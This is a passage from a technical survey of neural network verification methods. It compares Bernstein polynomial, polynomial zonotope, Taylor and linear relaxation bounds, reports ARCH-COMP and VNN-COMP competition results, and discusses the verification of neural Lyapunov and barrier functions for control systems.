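POLAR-Express adds parallel computation and a faster method for ReLU. Wang and colleagues compared it with six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables and reported that it was the most efficient and gave the tightest reachable sets. These are the developers' own tests, and the tools have changed since 2023.

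### BERN-NN and polynomial zonotopes

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) bounds every ReLU neuron between two Bernstein polynomials in the network's inputs. The smallest and largest coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial bound its range, so finding an output bound takes no optimisation. Unlike a Taylor model, BERN-NN doesn't cut off high-degree terms at each layer. With order-2 polynomials for each ReLU, the degree doubles at every hidden layer and would reach 1,024 after ten. To limit this growth, the tool can replace its polynomials with linear ones at regular intervals. The number of coefficients also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

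To show that Bernstein polynomials fit a ReLU better, Fatnassi and colleagues compare the areas between the upper and lower bounds on [−6, 10]. They give 80 for both the triangle relaxation and zonotopes, and 37.5 and 28.1 for Bernstein polynomials of orders 2 and 3. This comparison is too favourable to Bernstein polynomials, because 80 is the area of a relaxation whose lower line is the constant 0. With CROWN's rule, the lower line has slope 1 and the area is 48. The parallel lines of a zonotope give 60. The full triangle, which uses both lower lines, has an area of 30, so a Bernstein polynomial needs order 3 to achieve a smaller area.

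The measured gains are also smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that the paper's abstract claims over linear methods. On random networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the gap between BERN-NN's upper and lower bounds, averaged over the input box, was about 10 per cent smaller than α-CROWN's, and BERN-NN took 25 per cent less time. BERN-NN had the smallest average gap on five of six control networks, and α-CROWN had the smallest on the sixth. Comparing average gaps may disadvantage α-CROWN, which is designed to lower the highest point of its upper bound.

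POLAR's average gap on these six networks was 5 to 23 times BERN-NN's, although POLAR was faster on all of them. The input boxes were 2 to 6 units wide in every direction. De Weerdt and colleagues saw Taylor remainders grow very large in this setting, so we can probably infer little from the result about POLAR on the much smaller sets common in closed-loop problems.

Polynomial zonotopes are the basis of CORA's method for networks, which Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues introduced in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022). Since they allow powers of the shared symbols, they can use the Taylor expansions above directly. In the running example, with x = 0.5 + 0.1e₁, this gives

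f(x) = 0.2995 + 0.0054e₁ − 0.0092e₁² + 0.0009e₂ + 0.0002e₃.

The upper bound is again 0.3013, compared with 0.3094 for the ordinary zonotope. Each error has its own symbol, so errors can cancel in later layers, whereas a Taylor model's error intervals would add up. Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify polynomial zonotopes as range over-approximations, because the zonotopes' symbols are not the variables of the initial state.

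### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verification tools for physical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents that category's results for four tools, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach uses CROWN's linear bounds for the network and Flow*'s Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Immrax uses interval methods and CROWN.

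The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate problems. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons updates the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The verifier must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds, for every starting position and speed in a given range.

The table gives running times in seconds. A plain number means that the tool proved the property, "false" that it found a violation, and a dash that the tool has no listed result:

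| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Cart on a spring, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | false, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
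| Double pendulum, second controller | false, 5.6 | false, 1.2 | false, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | false, 6.8 | false, 6.1 | false, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | smaller set only | unknown | – | – |

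The remaining eight problems come from the twelfth benchmark, a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. CORA and CROWN-Reach settled all eight, each in under 0.4 seconds, and JuliaReach settled the four it attempted. No two tools disagreed on any problem. However, the full benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations after each advisory, and the tools checked only simplified versions in which the pilot always chooses the middle one or the one that leads closest to the intruder.

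CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 problems, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. Immrax's results are not directly comparable because the tool assumes that the network updates its control continuously. The single-pendulum controller fails under that assumption, although three tools proved that it works with periodic updates. For attitude control, the table in Sasaki and colleagues' report marks immrax's result as a violation, but the text describes it as a proof.

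No tool fully solved spacecraft docking or the cart-pole. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the nonlinear safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second task takes 500 control periods, and the bounds can get looser in each one. CORA solved a reduced version of the cart-pole in 227 seconds, with every initial range shrunk to 40 per cent of its width.

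CORA needed 411.6 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard navigation controller, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Training on sets is the closed-loop counterpart of training a network to have tight intervals.

### Taylor models for the plant, simpler bounds for the network

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models only for the plant, which suggests that higher-order polynomials are more useful there than in the network. The plants have at most 12 state variables and smooth equations, and the verifier has to follow them accurately through time. The networks have hundreds of neurons, and a separate polynomial for each would take much more computation. Straight lines also fit an activation well when the set of states is small.

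Linear bounds can also preserve the control's dependence on the state, which was needed in the simple loop above. The control there was u = −x, which a linear formula represents exactly. CROWN-Reach inserts its linear bounds symbolically into the plant's Taylor models, so the flowpipe keeps this dependence. An earlier combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow*, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, passed on only the control's range.

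JuliaReach's speedups since 2025 also suggest that much of the verification time is spent on the plant. After its developers rewrote their Taylor model libraries, the time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes, and the time for the cart on a spring with a ReLU controller fell from 232 to 66 seconds.

The quadrotor results are evidence for using curved bounds on the network too. The quadrotor's wide starting set spans 0.8 in each of six state variables. CROWN-Reach had to split it into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only on a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved the property about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach. CORA and CROWN-Reach also analyse the plant differently, so the network bounds may not explain the whole difference in speed.

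The competition results don't show whether using Taylor models throughout would do better, because neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig 2.0 took part in 2026. The competition's networks were also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

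## Which method does best on the same problem?

The worked network lets us compare all the methods so far on one problem. These upper bounds hold for f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on the undivided box [0.4, 0.6], where the true maximum is 0.3003:

| Method | What it needs for this box | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant (product of norms) | output at the centre | 0.599 |
| Interval bound propagation | a range for each neuron | 0.454 |
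| Local Lipschitz constant | output at the centre, a range of slopes for each neuron | 0.340 |
| First-order Taylor, size of the curvature only | output and gradient at the centre, a range of curvatures for each neuron | 0.3164 |
| Linear relaxation | two lines for each neuron | 0.3085 |
| Second-order Taylor (HITAB) | output, gradient and Hessian at the centre, a range of third derivatives | 0.3059 |
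| Taylor model of order 2 | a quadratic polynomial and an error interval for each neuron | 0.3013 |
| First-order Taylor, size and sign of the curvature | the same as with the size only | 0.3006 |

The local Lipschitz constant and every method below it in the table prove f(x) ≤ 0.35. Using more derivatives doesn't always give a tighter bound. Linear relaxation uses no derivative of the whole network, yet its bound is tighter than the first-order bound that ignores the sign of the curvature. HITAB's bound is looser than the first-order bound that uses that sign. The two neurons nearly cancel, so methods that keep track of signs do well here.

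The methods rank differently on a network without this cancellation. For tanh(2x) + tanh(x) on the same box, interval bound propagation gives 1.3707, which is exact because both neurons are largest at x = 0.6. Linear relaxation with tangents at the midpoints gives 1.3864, and the first-order bound that uses the size of the curvature gives 1.4050.

The example also favours Taylor bounds. With one input, the Hessian is a single number whose sign is easy to use, and with one hidden layer, the bound on the Hessian is nearly exact. Singla and Feizi found that this bound can be far too loose in deeper networks. We also can't use a two-neuron network to compare running times.

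### How fast the gaps close

A verifier that splits boxes needs bounds that tighten quickly as the boxes shrink. If we make the box ten times narrower, [0.49, 0.51], and recompute every bound except the global Lipschitz constant of 3, the excess over the true maximum changes as follows:

| Method | Excess on [0.4, 0.6] | Excess on [0.49, 0.51] | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 0.299 | 0.0296 | 10 |
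| Interval bound propagation | 0.153 | 0.0157 | 10 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.0398 | 0.00042 | 94 |
| First-order Taylor, size only | 0.0161 | 0.00019 | 87 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.0083 | 0.00013 | 65 |
| Second-order Taylor | 0.0056 | 0.00009 | 61 |
| First-order Taylor, size and sign | 0.0003 | 0.000002 | 170 |

With intervals or a fixed Lipschitz constant, the excess shrinks in proportion to the width of the box. With the next four methods, it shrinks with the square of the width once the box is small. Their factors are below 100 because the function peaks inside the larger box, while its maximum on the smaller one is at the edge. The last method approaches a cubic rate on still smaller boxes because the range of the second derivative also narrows.

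The local Lipschitz constant reaches the quadratic rate only because we recomputed it for the smaller box. ReachLipBnB doesn't recompute the constant, so its rate stays linear.

Sharifi and Fazlyab stress that their first-order approximation has the network's exact gradient at the centre, while CROWN's lines generally don't. The difference is small in the running example, where CROWN's upper line has a slope of 0.05445 and the gradient is 0.05350. The mismatch vanishes as the box shrinks, so an exact gradient doesn't give the first-order bound a faster convergence rate than linear relaxation.

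The rate matters more with several inputs. A method with a linear rate must split each input's range into 100 equal pieces to cut the excess to a hundredth, while a method with a quadratic rate needs only 10. With six inputs, the linear method needs 10¹² boxes and the quadratic method needs 10⁶. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by splitting only where the maximum could still lie.

### Depth against other set-based methods

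Sharifi and Fazlyab also compared their verifier with three methods that pass sets through the network layer by layer. They enclosed the reachable sets of small random tanh networks and measured these times in seconds:

| Hidden layers | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Polynomial zonotopes | First-order Taylor with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
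| 3 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 47.5 |

With three hidden layers, the first-order method took almost 300 times as long as polynomial zonotopes. Its sets are tighter, but the only evidence is plots without measured areas.

The methods also did different amounts of work. The first-order verifier maximised the output in 16 directions and split boxes until each maximum was known to within 0.01. The other three methods had no accuracy target. A fairer test would split the input box for them too, until all four methods reached the same accuracy. Even so, the first-order method took 950 times as long with three hidden layers as with one, which fits the way curvature bounds loosen with depth.

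The activation function also affects the running time. On a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the first-order method took 0.43 seconds with tanh and 0.16 seconds with the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, it was faster than Taylor models (0.40 seconds) and polynomial zonotopes (0.37 seconds). The sigmoid's largest second derivative is an eighth of tanh's, so the remainder is much smaller for similar weights.

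The shape of the result may also affect the choice of method. The 16 directions give a polygon, which can't follow a dent in the reachable set, while a polynomial zonotope can. However, Sharifi and Fazlyab point out that it is hard to check whether a polynomial zonotope overlaps an unsafe region.

### What running time measures

In another experiment, Sharifi and Fazlyab put five bounds into the same branch-and-bound program and ran it on a single step of the double integrator, with a tolerance of 0.01. CROWN-IBP in this table is a cheaper form of CROWN that takes the ranges of the hidden neurons from interval bound propagation. The number of boxes is an average over four maximisation problems:

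| Bound | Boxes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| CROWN | 1 | 3.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 | 3.2 |
| Lipschitz | 4 | 0.12 |
| First-order Taylor | 3.5 | 0.04 |

CROWN was tight enough to finish without any splitting, but it took about 80 times as long as the first-order bound. The calculation is too small to explain this. The controller has 20 hidden neurons and about a hundred weights, and Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on a network hundreds of times larger in about a minute. The time for interval bound propagation is even harder to explain, because that method needs less computation than CROWN. Even if the 15.6 seconds cover all four problems, the program spent nearly half a second on each box.

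Sharifi and Fazlyab don't explain these times. A likely cause is fixed overhead, such as setting up a general-purpose library for every call. The number of boxes is therefore a better way to compare the methods here, because the times mostly depend on how the programs were written. CROWN did best by that measure. The times still matter to someone who has to use these particular programs, but they aren't evidence that a first-order bound takes less computation than CROWN.

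One way to reduce this problem is to give each program the same time and compare the sets it returns. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared their method this way with ReachMM, a verifier that splits boxes based on how fast they contract. With about one second each on the double integrator, their method returned tighter sets, especially at later time steps. They also searched over both programs' settings and compared the sets' volumes for different time budgets. This is a better design, but efficient code still helps, because a faster program can examine more boxes per second.

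### The rules of VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers under common rules since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers that cost the same to rent, and each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor. The time limits within a benchmark can normally total at most six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds.

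A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

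A tool gets no extra points for speed as long as it finishes within the time limit. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust the time limits for it. In 2025, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV, with α,β-CROWN at 6.0 seconds. These start-up times would dominate any comparison of running times on a network as small as the double integrator's controller.

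### The 2025 results

In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues give these results for the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
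| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The scores and solved instances use the strict check, under which a counterexample must violate the property when the organisers run the network. The organisers added a second count because rounding made some counterexamples violate the property on one machine but not on another. This count also accepts counterexamples that fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶, so more claimed proofs count as wrong. With this tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600, which means that no tool beat it on any of the 16 benchmarks.

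The score partly reflects how many benchmarks a tool supports. Nnenum solved about 500 more instances than NNV but scored lower under the strict check, because it entered 11 benchmarks and NNV entered 15.

SobolBox reported 1,122 proofs under the strict check, more than PyRAT. It estimates the output range by sampling and local optimisation, which doesn't give output bounds in our sense, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. With tolerance, it gave 437 wrong answers, where its estimate missed a violation or came too close to one to be safe.

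A zero in the last two columns doesn't show that a tool is sound, because the organisers notice a wrong proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this with instances whose answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench contains only false properties, with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, so any claimed proof indicates a bug. SAT ReLU turns random 3-SAT problems into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness argument.

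Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, 24 benchmarks in the regular track and six in the extended track, which is for less widely supported problems. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA.

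Under the new tolerance rule, a counterexample whose output misses the required value by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it can no longer make another tool's proof count as wrong. Only a counterexample that passes the strict check can do that.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised linear relaxation, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Nnenum, an older tool from the same university, came eleventh. It supports fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor, so the gap between the two tools is weak evidence of how well star sets work as a method.

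NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth place is just as hard to attribute to its method. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. PyRAT, which overtook it, was now running on a machine with a graphics processor. The regular track also grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks, and half of that growth could have come from problems that suit some tools better than others.

SuperSimple is a useful baseline. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, built it partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good verifiers.

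### Smooth networks are almost absent

None of the 13 teams describes using an end-to-end Taylor bound or a bound on the Hessian. The competition offers few problems to which such bounds apply, so their absence doesn't show that they perform badly. Ladner and colleagues list the network types of 25 benchmarks. Four include a sigmoid, but always with ReLU, which rules out a Hessian bound for the whole network. A fifth is a vision transformer with 3,072 inputs. It uses softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities. Two more benchmarks include vision transformers, whose attention layers normally use softmax. Tanh does not appear in the list.

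The competition therefore gives strong evidence that linear relaxation with branch and bound is the best general approach for ReLU networks. It gives little evidence about small tanh controllers, for which Sharifi and Fazlyab designed their method. Such controllers appear in the closed-loop competition ARCH-COMP, where no tool used end-to-end Taylor bounds in 2026 either.

The most informative missing experiment would be to compare GenBaB with the first- and second-order Taylor verifiers on the same tanh networks of several depths, under the same time limit.

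### Choosing a method

For a ReLU network or a network with many inputs, the evidence favours linear relaxation with branch and bound. End-to-end Taylor bounds are worth trying on a smooth network with few inputs and one or two hidden layers, particularly if the property holds by a small margin. If the designer can still train the network, training it for the chosen bound may matter more than the choice of bound. In the table, "complete to a tolerance" assumes that the verifier also splits the input box:

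| Method | Activations | Inputs | Depth | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | almost any | thousands, but few if it must split the box | loosens quickly unless training keeps intervals tight | sound; complete to a tolerance | about two ordinary runs per box |
| Global Lipschitz constant | any with bounded slope | few if it must split the box | product of norms loosens quickly; LipSDP is tighter but slow | sound; complete to a tolerance | one constant per network, then one run per box |
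| Local Lipschitz constant | any with bounded slope | hundreds or thousands for small changes | loosens more slowly with RecurJac | sound; complete to a tolerance | new slope ranges for every box |
| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | almost any | thousands | about 20 layers in the deepest image benchmarks | sound; complete for ReLU, to a tolerance for smooth networks | backward passes for every subproblem, fast on graphics processors |
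| Exact solvers | ReLU | depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons | small networks | sound and complete | exponential in the worst case |
| First-order Taylor | smooth | up to six in the control experiments | one or two hidden layers, more after training for low curvature | sound; complete to a tolerance | one gradient per box, plus curvature bounds |
| Second-order Taylor (HITAB) | smooth, with bounded third derivatives | six in the only experiment | two hidden layers in the only experiment | sound; complete to a tolerance | one gradient and one Hessian per box |
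| Taylor models, layer by layer | smooth; also ReLU with Bernstein polynomials | about a dozen | a few hidden layers | sound, but can leave true properties unproved | one polynomial per neuron |

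## Which safety properties need bounds on the derivatives themselves?

The methods so far used derivatives only to bound the output. Some safety properties concern how the output changes, and these need bounds on the derivative itself. The running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), rises from 0.2841 to 0.2995 on [0.4, 0.5]. A function that oscillated between the same two values would have the same output bounds, so output bounds alone cannot show that f rises.

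### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. A bank may require this of income in a credit score, and an engineer may require that a car never brakes less hard because it is closing in faster. On an input box X, the property is

∂f/∂xᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

For a ReLU network, it is enough to check the slope on every flat facet.

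To prove that f never falls when xᵢ rises by t, one could also compare two runs of the network, as SABRE does for global robustness. But the two outputs are equal at t = 0, so the proof fails if the bound on their difference is at all loose there. The derivative can be positive by a margin, in which case a somewhat loose bound can still prove that it is positive.

### Stability and safe regions

The other two properties concern a physical system whose state x changes at the rate ẋ = F(x, u), where u is the control.

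A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that works like energy. It is zero at the rest point, which we can place at x = 0, and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every motion, the system settles at the rest point. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate ∇V·F, so a controller u = π(x) has to satisfy

∇V(x)·F(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

For the system ẋ = −x and V(x) = x², the left-hand side of the inequality is −2x². The region must be the set of all states where V is at most some level c, and it must lie inside the box where the inequality holds. The state then can't leave the region, because V would have to rise above c.

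A control barrier function B proves that a system can stay safe, whether or not it settles. The states with B(x) ≥ 0 must all be safe, which an ordinary output bound can prove by showing that B is negative at every unsafe state. In addition, each state with B(x) ≥ 0 must have a permitted control that stops B from falling too fast:

max over u of ∇B(x)·F(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set, where B = 0, the control must stop B from falling. Further inside, B may fall, but with α(B) = B it shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ and so never becomes negative.

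Both V and B can be neural networks. Training finds a function that satisfies the inequality at sampled states, and a verifier then has to prove that the inequality holds at all other states. The proof holds for all future time, whereas a flowpipe covers a fixed number of control periods.

### Linear bounds on a gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with L layers, the last of them linear, is

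∇f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁,

where Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix of the activation slopes in layer i. RecurJac and similar methods use an interval for each slope. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use lines instead, as CROWN does for the activations themselves.

They first compute the range of inputs that each neuron can receive, then draw one line above and one below the curve of the activation function's slope on that range. For tanh, this curve is a bell that bends downwards between about −0.66 and 0.66 and upwards elsewhere. An unstable ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so its two lines are the constants 0 and 1.

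With two or more hidden layers, uncertain slopes multiply each other. Suppose a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b in [b₁, b₂]. Then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. Using the upper ends a₂ and b₂ gives a second lower bound, and pairing the lower end of one variable with the upper end of the other gives two upper bounds. Together, these four bounds are called a McCormick relaxation. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, and Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally.

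For example, take a = x and b = 3 − x with x in [1, 2]. The true range of the product is [2, 2.25]. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 4]. The averaged McCormick bounds give [2, 2.5] because their x terms cancel. The method relaxes one such product at a time, from the last layer back to the first, until every entry of the gradient lies between two linear functions of the network's inputs.

The running example has one hidden layer, so it needs no products. To prove that f rises on [0.4, 0.5], we need a positive lower bound on f′(x) = 2(1 − tanh²(2x)) − (1 − tanh²(x)). With tangents to both slope curves at the midpoint,

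f′(x) ≥ 0.1518 − 2.0966(x − 0.45),

which is at least 0.047 on this box. The Taylor bounds of the earlier sections also work here if we move everything up by one derivative. A bound on f″ then limits how far f′ can stray from its value at the centre, and a bound on f‴ limits how far f′ can stray from its tangent.

| Information used | Lower bound on f′ | f proved to rise? |
|---|---|---|
| An interval for each activation slope | −0.016 | no |
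| f′ at the centre, global bound of 3.849 on the size of f″ | −0.041 | no |
| f′ at the centre, local bound of 2.320 on the size of f″ | 0.036 | yes |
| f′ and f″ at the centre, global bound of 18 on the size of f‴ | 0.025 | yes |
| A line for each activation slope | 0.047 | yes |
| Exact minimum | 0.054 | yes |

### Barrier functions with up to four states

The barrier condition multiplies the gradient of B by F, the physical system's rate of change. Vertovec and colleagues enclose F in its first-order Taylor polynomial plus an interval for the remainder. They then relax the products of F and ∇B in the same way as the products of slopes, which gives a linear lower bound on the whole condition.

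They cut the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the check fails, the opposite bounds may show that B does violate the condition. Otherwise the verifier cuts the simplex across its longest edge and tries again. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

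The experiments cover six systems, the largest of which is a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables. All the networks use tanh. Vertovec and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on identically trained networks. Each row is one system:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time (seconds) | dReal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
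| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.7 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.8 | no result |

The new verifier proved the condition on the whole state space in all six cases and was over 300 times faster in the two that dReal finished. Part of this advantage comes from the hardware, since dReal runs only on CPUs. Vertovec and colleagues left out earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for barrier functions because they require ReLU networks. The results therefore show that linear bounds beat an SMT solver, but not how they compare with other ways of bounding a gradient.

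The paper's rule for tanh also has a mistake. If a neuron's input range contains zero, the printed lower line is the tangent at the left end of the range, which isn't always below the curve. On [−0.1, 3], this tangent reaches 2.97 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.995. The program may use a correct rule, but the printed one would make the verifier unsound.

### Lyapunov functions with up to eight states

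Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) use the Taylor approach in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They train the Lyapunov function V and the controller together, and build both from layers that guarantee a chosen global Lipschitz constant.

This choice slows the growth with depth that Singla and Feizi measured in curvature bounds. For these Lipschitz layers, Wei and colleagues prove that the bound on the Hessian grows only linearly with the number of layers, and the bound on the third derivatives grows quadratically. The restriction rules out little in principle, because multiplying V by a small positive number lowers its Lipschitz constant and leaves it a valid Lyapunov function.

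The system in their proofs also has a disturbance d, which can be any push of size at most ε(x):

ẋ = F(x, π(x)) + d.

The worst push points straight up the gradient of V, so the condition becomes

∇V(x)·F(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖ε(x) < 0.

Close to the rest point, the disturbance can outweigh the controller. Wei and colleagues therefore require V to decrease only outside a small ball around that point, and conclude only that the state ends up near it. Excluding the ball also makes verification easier, because V and its rate of change both approach zero near the rest point, where a loose bound could not prove a strict inequality.

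On each box, the verifier expands both ∇V and F around the centre and bounds the remainders. It keeps splitting boxes until the condition holds everywhere or it finds a violation. These are the times for the decrease condition when V has one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons. "Lipschitz only" is the same search with a Lipschitz bound on the whole condition and no Taylor expansion:

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Lipschitz only | With Taylor expansions |
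|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 s, half the runs timed out | 4.4 s | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Unicycle on a path | 2 | 3.8 s | failed | not given | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s, three of four runs timed out | failed | not given | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 hours | failed | over 4 hours | 13.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 hours | failed | not given | 506 s |
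| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | failed | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The higher derivatives slow the search on the pendulum but are necessary on the cart-pole, where the run with a three-hidden-layer network took 78 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed because of numerical or internal errors, so its failures give little evidence of how tight its bounds would be.

Proving that V is positive away from the rest point needs only an output bound, so it allows a fairer comparison with α,β-CROWN. On the cart-pole with three hidden layers, α,β-CROWN took 7.7 seconds and the Taylor method took 0.5. This is rare evidence that end-to-end Taylor bounds can compete with linear relaxation on the same tanh networks. But the networks were designed to have small derivatives, and the times include any fixed overhead in each program.

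A proof may cover only a small part of the state space. The region in which the pendulum provably stays covers 72 per cent of its box of states, but the cart-pole's covers 5.4 per cent. With a standard linear controller, the figures were 23 per cent for the pendulum and 0.2 per cent for the cart-pole.

The proofs also seem to lack one step. Wei and colleagues set the level c to the lowest value of V at sampled points on the edge of the box. They then verify that V is positive, that it decreases and that it is below c on the small ball. But V could still fall below c between the samples, and the state could leave the box there. An output bound on V over the faces of the box would settle whether this can happen, and it should take far less computation than verifying the decrease condition.

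### What if the model of the physical system is wrong?

Lyapunov and barrier proofs hold for the F that the engineer wrote down. If the real vehicle is heavier or its tyres have less grip, the proof may not hold for it. The usual solution is to treat the difference between the model and the real system as a disturbance, as in the condition above. If the difference never exceeds ε(x), the proof covers the real system too. Vertovec and colleagues assume an exact model, but the same solution works for barrier functions if we subtract ‖∇B(x)‖ε(x) from the left-hand side of the barrier condition.

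For this reply to work, someone has to supply ε. This is possible when the error comes from a deliberate simplification. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, consider a ReLU network N that stands in for a known F, for example because F is hard to analyse. They prove that

|Fⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x)| ≤ ε for every output j and every x in X.

Every motion of the original system is then also a motion of ẋ = N(x) + d for some disturbance d whose entries are at most ε. A proof that ẋ = N(x) + d is safe for every such d therefore also proves the original system safe.

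This method uses the derivatives of F, not those of the network. On each box, the verifier replaces F with its tangent plane plus an interval for the remainder. It then only has to prove that a ReLU network stays close to a linear function, which Marabou can decide exactly. If the remainder is too large or Marabou's counterexample is spurious, the verifier splits the box along the input that contributes most to the Taylor error.

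One test system is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x, for levels between 0.1 and 10. The second derivative of this rate is 1,000 times larger at the lowest level than at the highest, so boxes near the bottom must be much smaller. Mathiesen and colleagues certified a network with three layers of 64 neurons to within 0.007 in 3 seconds, compared with 459 seconds for dReal. Across nine systems, certifying networks of this size took 3 to 193 seconds, while dReal exceeded its one-hour limit on seven. dReal was faster on some very small networks, partly because Marabou takes time to set up each problem.

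The largest test compared two networks. The first had five layers of 1,024 neurons and had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables. The second had five layers of 128 neurons and imitated the first. Proving that their outputs differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The larger network used ReLU, which has no second derivative at its kink, so CROWN supplied its linear bounds. The proof doesn't cover the larger network's error in approximating the Lorenz system.

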